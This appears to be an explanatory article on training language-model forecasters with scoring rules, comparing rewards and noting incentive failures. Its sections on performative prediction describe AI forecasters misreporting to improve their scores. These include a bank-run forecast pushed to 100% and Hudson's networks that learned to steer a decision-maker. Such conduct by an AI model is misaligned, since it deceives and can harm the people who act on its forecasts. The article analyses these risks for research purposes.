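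- **Information** is variation in the forecasts that goes with the outcome. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails.
- **Noise** is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. A forecaster who sees an unrelated toss, and mistakes it for the first one, also says 50% or 0%.
- **Bias** is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time always says 36%.

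Murphy's decomposition can't always separate bias from noise. The forecaster misled by the unrelated toss and one who says 50% every time both have a Brier score of 0.25, a reliability term of 0.0625 and no resolution, even though the first forecaster's errors are all noise and the second's are all bias. Averaging many forecasters who were each misled by a different toss would give about 25% and a score of 0.1875, but averaging many who always say 50% would leave the score at 0.25.

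Noise can also lower Murphy's resolution. Suppose a forecaster sees two tosses and doesn't realise that only one of them counts. They say 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. In the BIN model, this forecaster has as much information as the one who saw only the first toss, plus some noise. Their resolution is 0.021, compared with 0.0625 for the forecaster who saw one toss.

Murphy's terms can be calculated directly from the forecasts and outcomes, but the BIN model needs assumptions. It assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity, which follows a bell curve, is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is a second such quantity. Bias is the difference between the two quantities' averages, information is their covariance (how far they vary together), and noise is the remaining variance in the forecaster's reading. The model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their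 own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

To explain why one forecaster scores better than another, the method changes bias, information and noise one at a time and records how much the expected Brier score improves. The result depends on the order of the changes, so it averages over all six possible orders. These are the contributions for the five trained models, as percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier score:

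| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

Of the rules compared, the Brier score produced the largest gain from information and the log score produced the largest gain from noise reduction, but the total improvement was almost the same for both. Under every rule, reducing bias contributed most to the improvement. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suggests that the untrained model had tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". In human forecasting tournaments held from 2011 to 2015, by contrast, Satopää and colleagues found that noise reduction contributed most to improvement,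 even when the forecasters had received training meant to reduce their biases.

### How firm the differences are

The main comparison has one training run per rule, so some of its differences may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds, the ranking on the Brier score reversed. The log-trained models did better, averaging 0.1651 against 0.1662 for the Brier-trained ones. Average AUC was 0.740 for both. Among the Brier-trained models alone, the Brier score ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than that between the four best rules in the main comparison, so those four rules are indistinguishable in overall accuracy.

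The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average, with a mean ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst of them was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained model. The BIN result also persisted. Compared with the log-trained models, the Brier-trained ones had more information, which improved the Brier score by 2.5%, but also more noise and more bias, which worsened it by 2.3% and 1.2% respectively.

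However, the information term can mislead, because a forecaster can raise it without learning anything. The BIN model measures forecasts on the probit scale, which converts each probability into a position on a bell curve. For example, an unbiased, noise-free forecaster might have an information value of 0.20 on questions with a base rate of 50%. If it multiplies every forecast's distance from 50% on that scale by 1.5, 30% becomes 22% and 70% becomes 78%. By the model's formulas, its information then rises to 0.28 and its noise rises from 0 to 0.12, although it still ranks the questions in the same order.

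The three-seed results fit this pattern, since the Brier-trained models had more information, more noise and the same average AUC. Part of their apparent information advantage may therefore come from a tendency to give more extreme forecasts. The main run provides some evidence against this explanation. With the median of five forecasts for each question, the Brier-trained model had an AUC of 0.771 and the log-trained model had 0.752, a difference that more extreme forecasts alone can't produce.

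These results come from one model and one data set, and the training settings were the same for every rule instead of being tuned separately. The rewards have very different ranges, since the penalty for the worst valid forecast is 6.9 under the log score, 1 under the Brier score and 0.5 under Beta(8,8). Unless the training algorithm cancels such differences, some of the results may reflect the size of the rewards rather than the shape of the rules.

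Lightning Rod Labs has a commercial interest in showing that its training works, but no obvious interest in which scoring rule performs best. The company generated the questions with its proprietary software, which is a greater difficulty for outsiders. Satopää and Tetlock also helped develop the BIN model, so an independent analysis would be useful.

No one seems to have independently replicated the five-rule comparison, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic describes training the same model on about 10,000 questions, also with eight rollouts each. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because bounded rewards make the updates less erratic, but gives no figures for the comparison. Its final model did well on a test that used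 a rescaled log score, which is further evidence that the scoring rule used in training needn't match the one used in testing.

*AlphaBet* also trained models on both scores, but to test GRPO's division by the standard deviation rather than to compare the scores. The collapse under the log reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* isn't relevant to yes/no questions, where the model can't choose its own answer.

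*REHEARSE* (2025) used another method and found little difference between rules. It has a model play a probability game scored by a proper rule, then puts the record of the game before the real question. Across two models, two data sets and five seeds, the log score did better than another strictly proper rule in 11 of 16 comparisons, but by an average of only 0.011 in ECE and 0.007 in Brier score, both within the normal variation between seeds. Results from such different set-ups are hard to combine. Xu and colleagues decline to rank forecasting systems across papers because benchmark papers often omit details such as the scaffold and the computing cost.

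### Which rule for which purpose

For rare events, the case for the log score is mostly theoretical. It is the only one of the five rules whose weight keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. Beta(2,8) favours low probabilities, but its weight peaks at 12.5% and falls to zero as the probability approaches zero. If both rules have the same total weight, Beta(2,8) gives less weight than the Brier score to thresholds below about 1.5%. It might suit events with a chance of 5% or 20%, but not events as rare as reactor accidents. The experiment can't show whether the log score is better for rare events, because 28.5% of its test questions resolved "yes" and it includes no separate results for rare events. Its log reward also didn't distinguish between reports below 0.1%.

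Developers can also combine rules. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a small model built for fast decisions, trains on a weighted average of the log loss and the Brier score, partly because the Brier score caps the penalty for rare confident errors. An average of two strictly proper rules is also strictly proper. The combined penalty still has no upper limit, but it is smaller for a confident mistake than the log loss alone would be, if the Brier score is on its usual scale.

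When people act directly on single forecasts, noise and miscalibration do the most harm because nothing averages them out. The log score has a modest advantage here, since the log-trained models had less noise and a lower average ECE. Overall accuracy doesn't help with the choice, because with one forecast per question, all the trained models except the Beta(8,8) one had Brier scores between 0.1653 and 0.1665.

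The Brier score looks like the better training target when a developer plans to average several forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of human forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. A forecaster with more information and more noise should therefore benefit more from averaging. With the median of five forecasts, the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, 0.1610 against 0.1627 for the log-trained model, and also the best log score. These gaps are small and come from one run of each model.

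Sampling the same model repeatedly removes only some of its noise. If the model misreads an article the same way every time, every forecast contains the same error. The three-seed analysis averaged five forecasts per question before comparing the models, and the Brier-trained ones still had more noise. Combining different models should remove more of the noise. In Mantic's best combination of five forecasts, two came from its Brier-trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, because the trained model was accurate and made different errors from the others. Turtel and colleagues suggest combining models trained on different scoring rules, but they haven't yet tested this.

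## When honest reporting is not the best strategy

The proof that honest reports get the best expected score depends on several conditions. John McCarthy stated one of them in 1956, when he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The forecaster must also want a good score rather than a high rank, and it must not be able to choose its questions. Even then, a score measures foresight only if the forecaster doesn't already know the answers and clear outcomes eventually arrive.

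### Forecasts that influence the outcome

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a bill will pass, and wavering legislators join whichever side looks likely to win. Say that if the newspaper reports a probability of q, the bill's chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6q. Only a report of 50% is correct after publication, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Researchers call such a report a fixed point, and an honest forecast here naturally means one at the fixed point.

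| Report | Chance after publication | Cost of being wrong about the chance | Cost of unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The expected Brier score for a report of q is 0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q), which is highest, and therefore worst, at the honest report of 50%. Reporting 100% overstates the bill's chance of passing by 20 points, but it also makes the vote more predictable, which lowers the expected score by more than the error raises it. Reporting 0% does equally well by making the bill likely to fail. Under the log score, reporting 0% or 100% risks an infinite penalty, but reports of about 84% or 16% still do better than 50%.

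Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem is general. Let f(q) be the event's probability after a report of q, and let G be the convex function behind the scoring rule. The expected score is G(q) + (f(q) − q)G′(q), and its slope is:

G″(q)(f(q) − q) + G′(q)f′(q)

At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the honest report can be best only if the second term is zero too. This happens only if small changes in the report have no influence there or G is flat there, as it is at 50% under the Brier and log scores. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases where the honest report is not the best one, even when only one honest report exists and the world dampens the forecast's influence. If the pattern of influence is drawn at random, then under mild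 assumptions an honest report between 0% and 100% is almost never the best one.

Under the Brier score, the same formula limits the gap between the best report and the resulting probability to half the steepest slope of f. For example, if a 10-point change in the forecast never moves the event's chance by more than 2 points, the gap is at most 10 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear influence. The gap averaged 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors.

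Even when the gap is small, the effect on the world can be large. In another of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reported 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run would match the report. By the paper's formula, though, the AI gets its best expected Brier score, 0.054, by reporting 100%, which makes the chance of a run 94.6%. An honest report of 10% would probably save the bank, but its expected score is worse, at 0.09.

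A forecaster whose forecast influences the event may score best by overstating or understating its confidence, depending on the kind of influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers two kinds. In the first, the event's chance moves towards the forecast, as with the bill. If an event would have a 70% chance without any influence and moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast, the best report under the Brier score is 80%, which makes the actual chance 72.5%. In the second, a confident forecast makes the event less certain, perhaps because a candidate's supporters think the election is won and stay at home, so the forecaster does best by understating its confidence.

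### Remedies and their costs

On yes/no questions, a suitable scoring rule can make the best report as close to honest as desired. The slope formula shows that G′ must be small compared with G″, as it is for a steep exponential function. For example, setting G′(q) = e^(60q) keeps the error about the bill below one percentage point. But an error near 67% would then count about 22,000 times as much as the same error near 50%, so a model trained on this rule might learn very little about questions with probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees such a small error has very uneven stakes. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

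Chan suggests paying a fixed reward and penalizing the forecaster if an audit finds a misreport. This works if the chance of detection grows with the size of the misreport. However, the auditor needs some idea of the true probability, and Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast, q, and the probability it brings about, f(q), so that making the event more predictable doesn't in itself improve the score. For the bill, the penalty (q − f(q))² would be zero at 50% and 0.04 at 100%. One outcome isn't enough to estimate this penalty, but if the same forecast leads to two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) equals the penalty on average. This might work for a forecast used in many similar hospitals, but not for a bill, which gets only one final vote.

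Another approach hides some of the forecasts. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a system trained only on occasions when nobody sees its answer, so influencing people cannot improve its training score. In a toy experiment, the system predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would make £100 without publicity, publishing a prediction of £100 would raise its profit to £130 and make the prediction wrong. The only published prediction that would come true is £175.

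Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes the general objection that someone who reads the answer no longer lives in the world it describes. But asking for a self-consistent answer leaves the system a choice when several exist. If announcing either a 10% or a 90% chance that a startup will succeed makes that number true, the system decides the startup's fate by choosing between them. Heitzig proposes removing this choice by having the system report a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule. However, proper scoring rules have difficulty eliciting sets, so this remedy doesn't offer a simple training reward. Self-consistency also may not be desirable where people want warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope the predictions will turn out false.

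### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a wave of Covid cases is above 50%, which prevents the wave. Otherwise, it does nothing and the wave comes. Dawid's adversary creates the same problem by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both remain correct after the government reads them.

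Conditional forecasts create a different incentive to misreport, because they can influence which option is chosen. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with a 2010 example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose a company can launch a product under plan A, with a 50% chance of success, or plan B, with a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the company to choose A and has an expected log score of −0.69. If the forecaster instead gives A a 20% chance and honestly gives B 25%, the company chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.56. The false forecast for A is never scored because the company never tries A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the company always chooses the plan that looks best.

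The company could choose at random, but then it would sometimes have to take plans it considers bad. It could reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out, but it would have to put a number on every outcome. Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters on the same outcome and giving each its own score minus the average of the others'. Steering the company towards a predictable plan then raises every forecaster's score equally, so none of them gains by doing it. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

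Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Unlike networks trained on the competitive score, those trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and their accuracy across all actions fell after an initial rise. This shows that training can produce manipulation, but Hudson made manipulation easy to learn by letting the training algorithm calculate how each forecast would change the decision.

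### Whether trained forecasters would learn to influence events

A model that trains on past events can't raise its score by influencing them. If it trained on live questions, its forecasts could affect the outcomes, and whether it learned to report honestly would depend on the training algorithm. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that if training improves each forecast while treating the observed outcome as given, it tends towards honest fixed points. If training instead reinforces whichever reports have scored highly, as GRPO does, it tends towards the best-scoring reports, whether or not they are honest.

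However, comparing rollouts on the same question might remove much of the incentive. The rollouts would share one real outcome, so if one made the event more predictable, similar rollouts would benefit too. Subtracting the group's mean score would then cancel most of the gain, much as in Hudson's competition. This is a deduction that experiments would need to confirm.

The incentive could also arise in other ways. Hudson notes that a model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it is deployed and has information that it can influence events. Competing developers who keep whichever forecaster has the best live record may also unintentionally favour one whose forecasts influence events. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that changing the learning algorithm can reveal an incentive that did not previously show in a system's behaviour.

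The published evidence for this seems to consist of theory and toy models. Xu and colleagues list the feedback between deployed forecasts and outcomes as a problem for future research. This feedback would matter most when many people follow a forecaster on questions such as bank runs, and very little for a private forecast about next week's weather.

### Contests that reward rank

A forecaster in a contest may have a better chance of winning with a report that has a worse expected score. Suppose ten people forecast a single question, with reports ranging from 35% to 80%, and only the most accurate wins a prize. An eleventh forecaster who believes 60% and reports it can't win, because someone else will be closer whether or not the event happens. Reporting 81% gives a 60% chance of winning. If the ten rivals see this too and all report 100%, an eleventh report of 100% would at best win a share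 of the prize. Reporting 0% is better, because it gives a 40% chance of winning the whole prize.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a less extreme contest with five numerical questions and 30 other participants. A forecaster who knew the true distribution of every answer and reported it finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% by luck alone. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These figures probably overstate the gain slightly, because they are the best results from the many distortions Sempere and Lawsen tried. With around ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

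Contests can reduce the incentive to misreport by asking more questions or by drawing the winner in a lottery that gives more tickets to forecasters with better scores. If a good score earns only a few extra tickets, forecasters have little reason to work hard, but if it earns very many, the incentive to misreport returns.

Forecasters can also abuse scores that measure accuracy relative to other participants. Sempere and Lawsen note that someone could create puppet accounts that forecast badly to make their own account look better by comparison. This would be especially easy with bots.

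Most AI training rewards the score itself, so it doesn't encourage the model to gamble for a higher rank. GRPO is an exception when it uses groups of two, because dividing by the standard deviation then preserves only the order of the rewards. The incentive to gamble applies more to developers, who can adjust a bot to win a tournament or enter several versions and publicise the luckiest. Sempere and Lawsen's evidence comes from simulations and platforms for humans, so it supports an argument about incentives in AI forecasting but doesn't show how developers behave.

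### Choosing the questions

An average score also depends on which questions a forecaster answers. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. Someone with an average of 0.16, for example, should skip anything between 20% and 80%, even if they know the exact probability. A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen their average whatever happened, because even its best possible score is worse than 0.16.

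Comparing each forecast with the crowd's doesn't solve the problem. If the crowd gives 5% to something that a forecaster knows is impossible, the forecaster can improve on the crowd's score by only 0.0025, so answering may lower their average advantage. Adding up the advantages instead of averaging them makes it worthwhile to answer every question, but it also rewards copying. Suppose half the participants say 20% and half say 60%. Someone who reports the average, 40%, beats the participants' average Brier score by 0.04 whether the event happens or not, without knowing anything about the question. AI systems that repeat market prices would benefit in the same way.

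The simplest remedy is to make everyone answer the same questions. Benchmarks and training sets for yes/no forecasting generally do this. Models do exploit a choice of questions when they have one, as the empty answers in *Beyond Binary Rewards* showed. Developers can still choose the questions in their own tests, so a good average on one of those is weaker evidence than the same average on somebody else's test.

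### Answers the model already knows

The scoring rule still rewards honesty when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. A model with access to the election result reports honestly when it gives the winner a 99% chance. But the score depends only on the report and the outcome, so it can't show whether the model predicted the result or recalled it.

Even a modest leak could explain the gains developers report. In the five-rule experiment, training on the Brier score lowered the model's Brier score by about 11%. A model could achieve the same improvement by learning to recognise leaked answers to about 11% of typical questions, without forecasting the others any better. The experiment may not have had such a leak, but filtering has to be thorough enough to rule out one of that size.

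Developers have found leaks, such as OpenForecaster questions that contained their own answers, and Xu and colleagues warn that some benchmark gains may reflect contamination. Of the five conditions, this one has the most clearly documented failures in AI forecasting.

### Outcomes that arrive late, rarely or unclearly

Some platforms score a forecast for each day that a question is open and then average the results. Sempere and Lawsen prove that one such method, which Good Judgment Open used, wasn't proper. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and if it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens, the forecast from the first two weeks makes up the whole score. Otherwise, it counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who reports q for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected Brier score of:

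0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

This is lowest when q is about 74%, although the forecaster believes the probability is 10%. Giving the first two weeks the same weight in both cases restores the incentive to report 10%. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the flaw and raised it during a US government tournament, but that other participants had voted against fixing it. The company's own superforecasters use a platform with a proper scoring rule.

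Training sets of resolved questions could contain a similar bias. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether an event will happen within a year, and 200 of the events do happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, about 100 questions have resolved "yes" and none has resolved "no". A model trained only on the resolved questions would learn to predict "yes" every time. Trainers can avoid this by leaving out every question until its original deadline has passed.

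A question about 2040 can't provide a reward today. Human forecasters may stop caring about distant scores. Sempere and Lawsen quote one who expected many points if a question resolved "yes" and doubted that he would care about it by the time it resolved "no", which might take five years. An AI forecaster has to learn from shorter questions, and nobody can check directly whether what it learns carries over to longer ones.

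Conditional questions resolve only if their condition comes true. For example, a forecast of the chance of a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election is scored only if that party wins. Honest reporting still gives the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the election, but the incentive to be honest is weaker when the condition is less likely. Misreporting by 20 percentage points normally worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04, but if the condition has a 5% chance of coming true, it worsens it by only 0.002.

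People who ask conditional questions often want to know about cause and effect, which the answer may not reveal. As Alexander explains, a party might win because the economy is already bad, so a high chance of economic trouble after its victory doesn't show that its policies would cause the trouble. No real event can settle what would have happened if the other party had won. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe what follows. They can then score the forecasts, though skill at the game may not carry over to elections.

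The experts Alexander spoke to still considered AI forecasters worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, though they expected gradual improvement. This is evidence that the models were less accurate, but it doesn't show that they were responding to a weak incentive.

Vague questions cause a different problem, because the forecaster is predicting how somebody will resolve them. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and the person who resolves the question makes a mistake 3% of the time in either direction. The question then resolves "yes" about 3.9% of the time, so a strictly proper rule rewards a report of 3.9%, almost four times the true chance. The same problem arises when a language model judges the answers in training, as one did for OpenForecaster. If the judge is consistently too lenient, the forecasting model maximizes its expected reward by reporting how likely the judge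 is to accept its answer.

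## Whether the gains come from better evidence or better reporting

Training can improve a forecaster's average score in different ways. On questions about interest rates, for example, the forecaster may now find a speech by the central bank's governor that it used to miss. It may have found the speech before training too, but now draw a better conclusion from it. Or it may only have adjusted its probabilities, which a simple formula could have done. The average score doesn't show which of these happened, so finding out takes further experiments.

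### The information gap and the reporting gap

*AlphaBet* compares three probabilities for each question: the best possible forecast from everything published by the forecast date, the best possible forecast from the articles the model actually found, and the forecast the model reports. The information gap is the average divergence between the best forecast from everything and the best forecast from the model's articles. The reporting gap is the average divergence between the best forecast from those articles and the model's report. Under the Brier score, divergence is the squared difference. The paper's proposition is:

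Expected regret = information gap + reporting gap

Regret here means how much worse the model's expected score is than that of the best forecast from everything published.

For example, suppose a model forecasts whether announced mergers will go through, and four kinds of merger are equally common:

| Merger | Best forecast from everything published | Best forecast from the model's articles | Report |
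|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The model's articles don't distinguish A from B or C from D, so the best forecast from them is always 10 points away from the best forecast from everything published. The information gap is therefore 0.1², or 0.01. Compared with the best forecast from the articles, the model's report is 20 points too low for A and B and 40 points too high for C and D, so the reporting gap is the average of 0.04 and 0.16, or 0.10. The two gaps add up to 0.11, which is the average squared difference between the model's reports and the best forecasts from everything published.

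These squared differences add up, unlike most, because 80% is the average of 90% and 70%, so the errors from missing information cancel out among mergers that look the same to the model. The general proof, which covers any strictly proper rule, assumes that the model has no information from after the forecast date. A model with such information could beat the supposedly best forecast.

Under the Brier score, the reporting gap always splits into miscalibration and misreading, as the algebra behind Murphy's decomposition shows. Recalibration removes only the miscalibration. Half of the mergers in the example go through, so recalibration would change every 60% to 50%, lowering the reporting gap only from 0.10 to 0.09. The remaining 0.09 comes from misreading, because the model's reports don't reflect the information in the articles that separates likely mergers from unlikely ones.

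Training on a proper score rewards a lower total, even if one of the two gaps grows. Suppose the model in the example learns to stop searching and report 50% for every merger. Its reporting gap falls from 0.10 to zero, because 50% is the best forecast without any articles. Its information gap rises from 0.01 to 0.10. The total still falls from 0.11 to 0.10, so training would reinforce the change.

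*AlphaBet* suggests that a milder version of this may have occurred in a model its researchers trained with OpenForecaster's method, which supplies fixed news excerpts and never lets the model search during training. When allowed to search at test time, this model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score was worse than the untrained model's on one benchmark (0.765 against 0.731) and better on another (0.583 against 0.612). Gathering less evidence may not fully explain the worse score, because OpenForecaster's method produces one answer with one probability, and the researchers had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options, which averaged about seven.

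### What AlphaBet's training improved

The forecaster in *AlphaBet* does its own research. It searches a dated archive of news, opens articles and runs short programs before giving its probabilities. The researchers trained it on each event at several dates before the outcome, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. They tested it on 797 forecasts about 230 later events from a benchmark called Forecast-Dojo, and on 343 questions from FutureX. The Brier scores below use the original scale from 0 to 2:

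| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: Brier score | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | FutureX: Brier score | FutureX: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| Untrained model | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| Untrained model in the BLF scaffold | 0.671 | 45.8% | 0.592 | 51.1% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
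| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event closed, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The best version still did worse than the crowd on Forecast-Dojo. Its average log score was 0.40 below the crowd's on the same dates, compared with 0.73 below for the untrained model.

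The rise in accuracy is evidence that training did more than make the model's probabilities more or less extreme. Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the option the model rated most likely turned out to be right, and such an adjustment doesn't change which option that is. Some of the rise may instead come from a drop in unreadable forecasts, which the researchers counted as wrong.

The BLF row shows the improvement without training. BLF makes the model keep a running record of its probabilities and evidence, then averages four forecasts. This produced 0.060 of the 0.105 improvement on Forecast-Dojo, but only 0.020 of the 0.084 improvement on FutureX.

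### Swapping the articles and the readers

To separate searching from reading, the researchers saved the articles that each model had found. For every Forecast-Dojo task, they kept four sets from the untrained model and four from the trained one. A set contained the search results and the text of the articles the model had opened, but none of its queries, notes or reasoning. Four models then forecast from these sets without tools, and also from the question alone. Two were the untrained and trained versions of the same model, GLM-4.5-Air, and the others were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are their Brier scores:

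| Reader | Untrained model's articles | Trained model's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| Untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

The trained model's articles improved every reader's score, by 0.011 to 0.016. Two of the readers were outside models that had no part in the training, so the articles must be more useful in general and not just suited to the trained model's own habits. But the improvement is small compared with the 0.10 to 0.12 that readers gained from having the untrained model's articles instead of none. The swap also can't show whether the trained model chose better articles or simply collected more of them.

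Changing the model that reads the articles made a much larger difference. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.060 or 0.058, depending on which model's articles they read. The trained model with its own articles scored 0.074 better than the untrained model with its own articles. About a fifth of that gain comes from the articles and the rest from the model reading them, whichever is changed first.

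These figures measure how useful the articles were to particular readers, which isn't quite the same as the information gap. Measuring that gap would require the best possible forecast from a set of articles, which nobody can calculate. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.623 with the untrained model's articles, slightly better than the trained model did with its own, so the untrained model failed to use a good deal of the information in its articles.

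The swap also leaves part of the original improvement unexplained, because training improved the Brier score by 0.105 in the main test but by only 0.074 in the swap. Nearly all the difference comes from the untrained model, which scored 0.731 when it searched and forecast in one session but 0.702 when it only had to read its saved articles. This may be partly due to scoring, since an unreadable forecast received the worst possible score in the main test but counted as equal probabilities for every option in the swap. In the swap, the researchers also gave the GLM models a second attempt when a report was cut off. Some of the 0.105 improvement may therefore come from the model learning to finish a long session with a usable answer.

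### How much of the reader's gain is reshaping

The trained model's advantage of about 0.06 with articles combines better interpretation of the articles with better reporting of probabilities. Forecasts made without articles help separate the two, because they don't depend on interpreting articles. The trained model's advantage on those forecasts was 0.035.

Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every option the same probability, so it was overconfident. The trained model scored 0.765, about the same as equal probabilities. A large part of the 0.035 improvement probably comes from reducing this overconfidence, which recalibration could also have done.

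However, some of the 0.035 may come from real knowledge. The trained model may have learned which kinds of options usually win. Its training events also ran from August 2025 to February 2026, after the base model's release, so it may have learned recent facts that helped with questions about the spring.

*AlphaBet* takes the trained model's additional advantage with articles, about 0.025, as a sign that it gets more out of what it reads. This is plausible, but subtracting the advantage without articles from the advantage with them assumes that reshaping helps equally in both cases. If articles make the untrained model more overconfident, for example because one dramatic article pushes it from 60% to 95%, some of the 0.025 also comes from reshaping. If articles make it less overconfident, better reading accounts for more than 0.025. Recalibrating the untrained model separately with and without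 articles would help settle this.

### Training with the evidence fixed

Most other trained forecasters receive their evidence in the prompt. Training can't change that evidence, so any improvement must come from how they turn it into a probability.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a model with 14 billion weights on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with news headlines from before each forecast date. The first runs used 10,000 questions, and later runs added 100,000 generated by software. The reward was the negative Brier score, and the later runs also penalised gibberish and unexplained answers. Training used each question once, in chronological order, and every test forecast date came after the last training question had resolved.

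Versions of the paper differ in their figures. These come from the one with 1,265 test questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The paper describes the trained model's accuracy as equal to o1's in one place and significantly better in another. The p-value for the difference in Brier scores is below 0.05 but not below 0.01, so "at least equal" seems a fair summary. Combining seven forecasts helped the trained model, though probably not much, since another trained model listed without this step scored 0.192. Market prices were far more accurate than any of the models.

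Calibration accounts for a substantial part of these differences. As before, recalibrating a model with hindsight would lower its Brier score by at least the square of its ECE. For the untrained model, that is 0.008, about a third of the 0.025 improvement from training. For o1, it is 0.009, which would lower its score to 0.193 or less and remove most of the trained model's lead. Recalibrating the trained model in the same way would lower its score too, by at least 0.004.

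The paper also simulated buying one share on every test question at the market price plus one cent. The trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. A profit against market prices may reflect better information, but it can also come from recalibration, which changes a bet when it moves a forecast from one side of the price to the other. If prices were generally too high, a model that lowered all its forecasts would bet on "no" more often and make money without better information about any event.

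Mantic's guest post for Thinking Machines describes a system with separate research and prediction phases. Research agents gather material on each question and summarise it in a prompt. A second model then combines several scenarios to describe when the event might happen, and the system uses this description to calculate the probability that it happens before the deadline. Mantic completed all the research before training began and trained only the second model, GPT-OSS-120B. It used the Brier score as the reward and omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

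Mantic tested the model on unseen questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The test used the log score, rescaled so that a forecast of 50% gets 0 points and a perfect forecast gets 100:

- A constant forecast of 18.8%, the "yes" rate in the previous tournament, got 22.3 points.
- The untrained model got 38.6 points.
- The trained model got 45.8 points, marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

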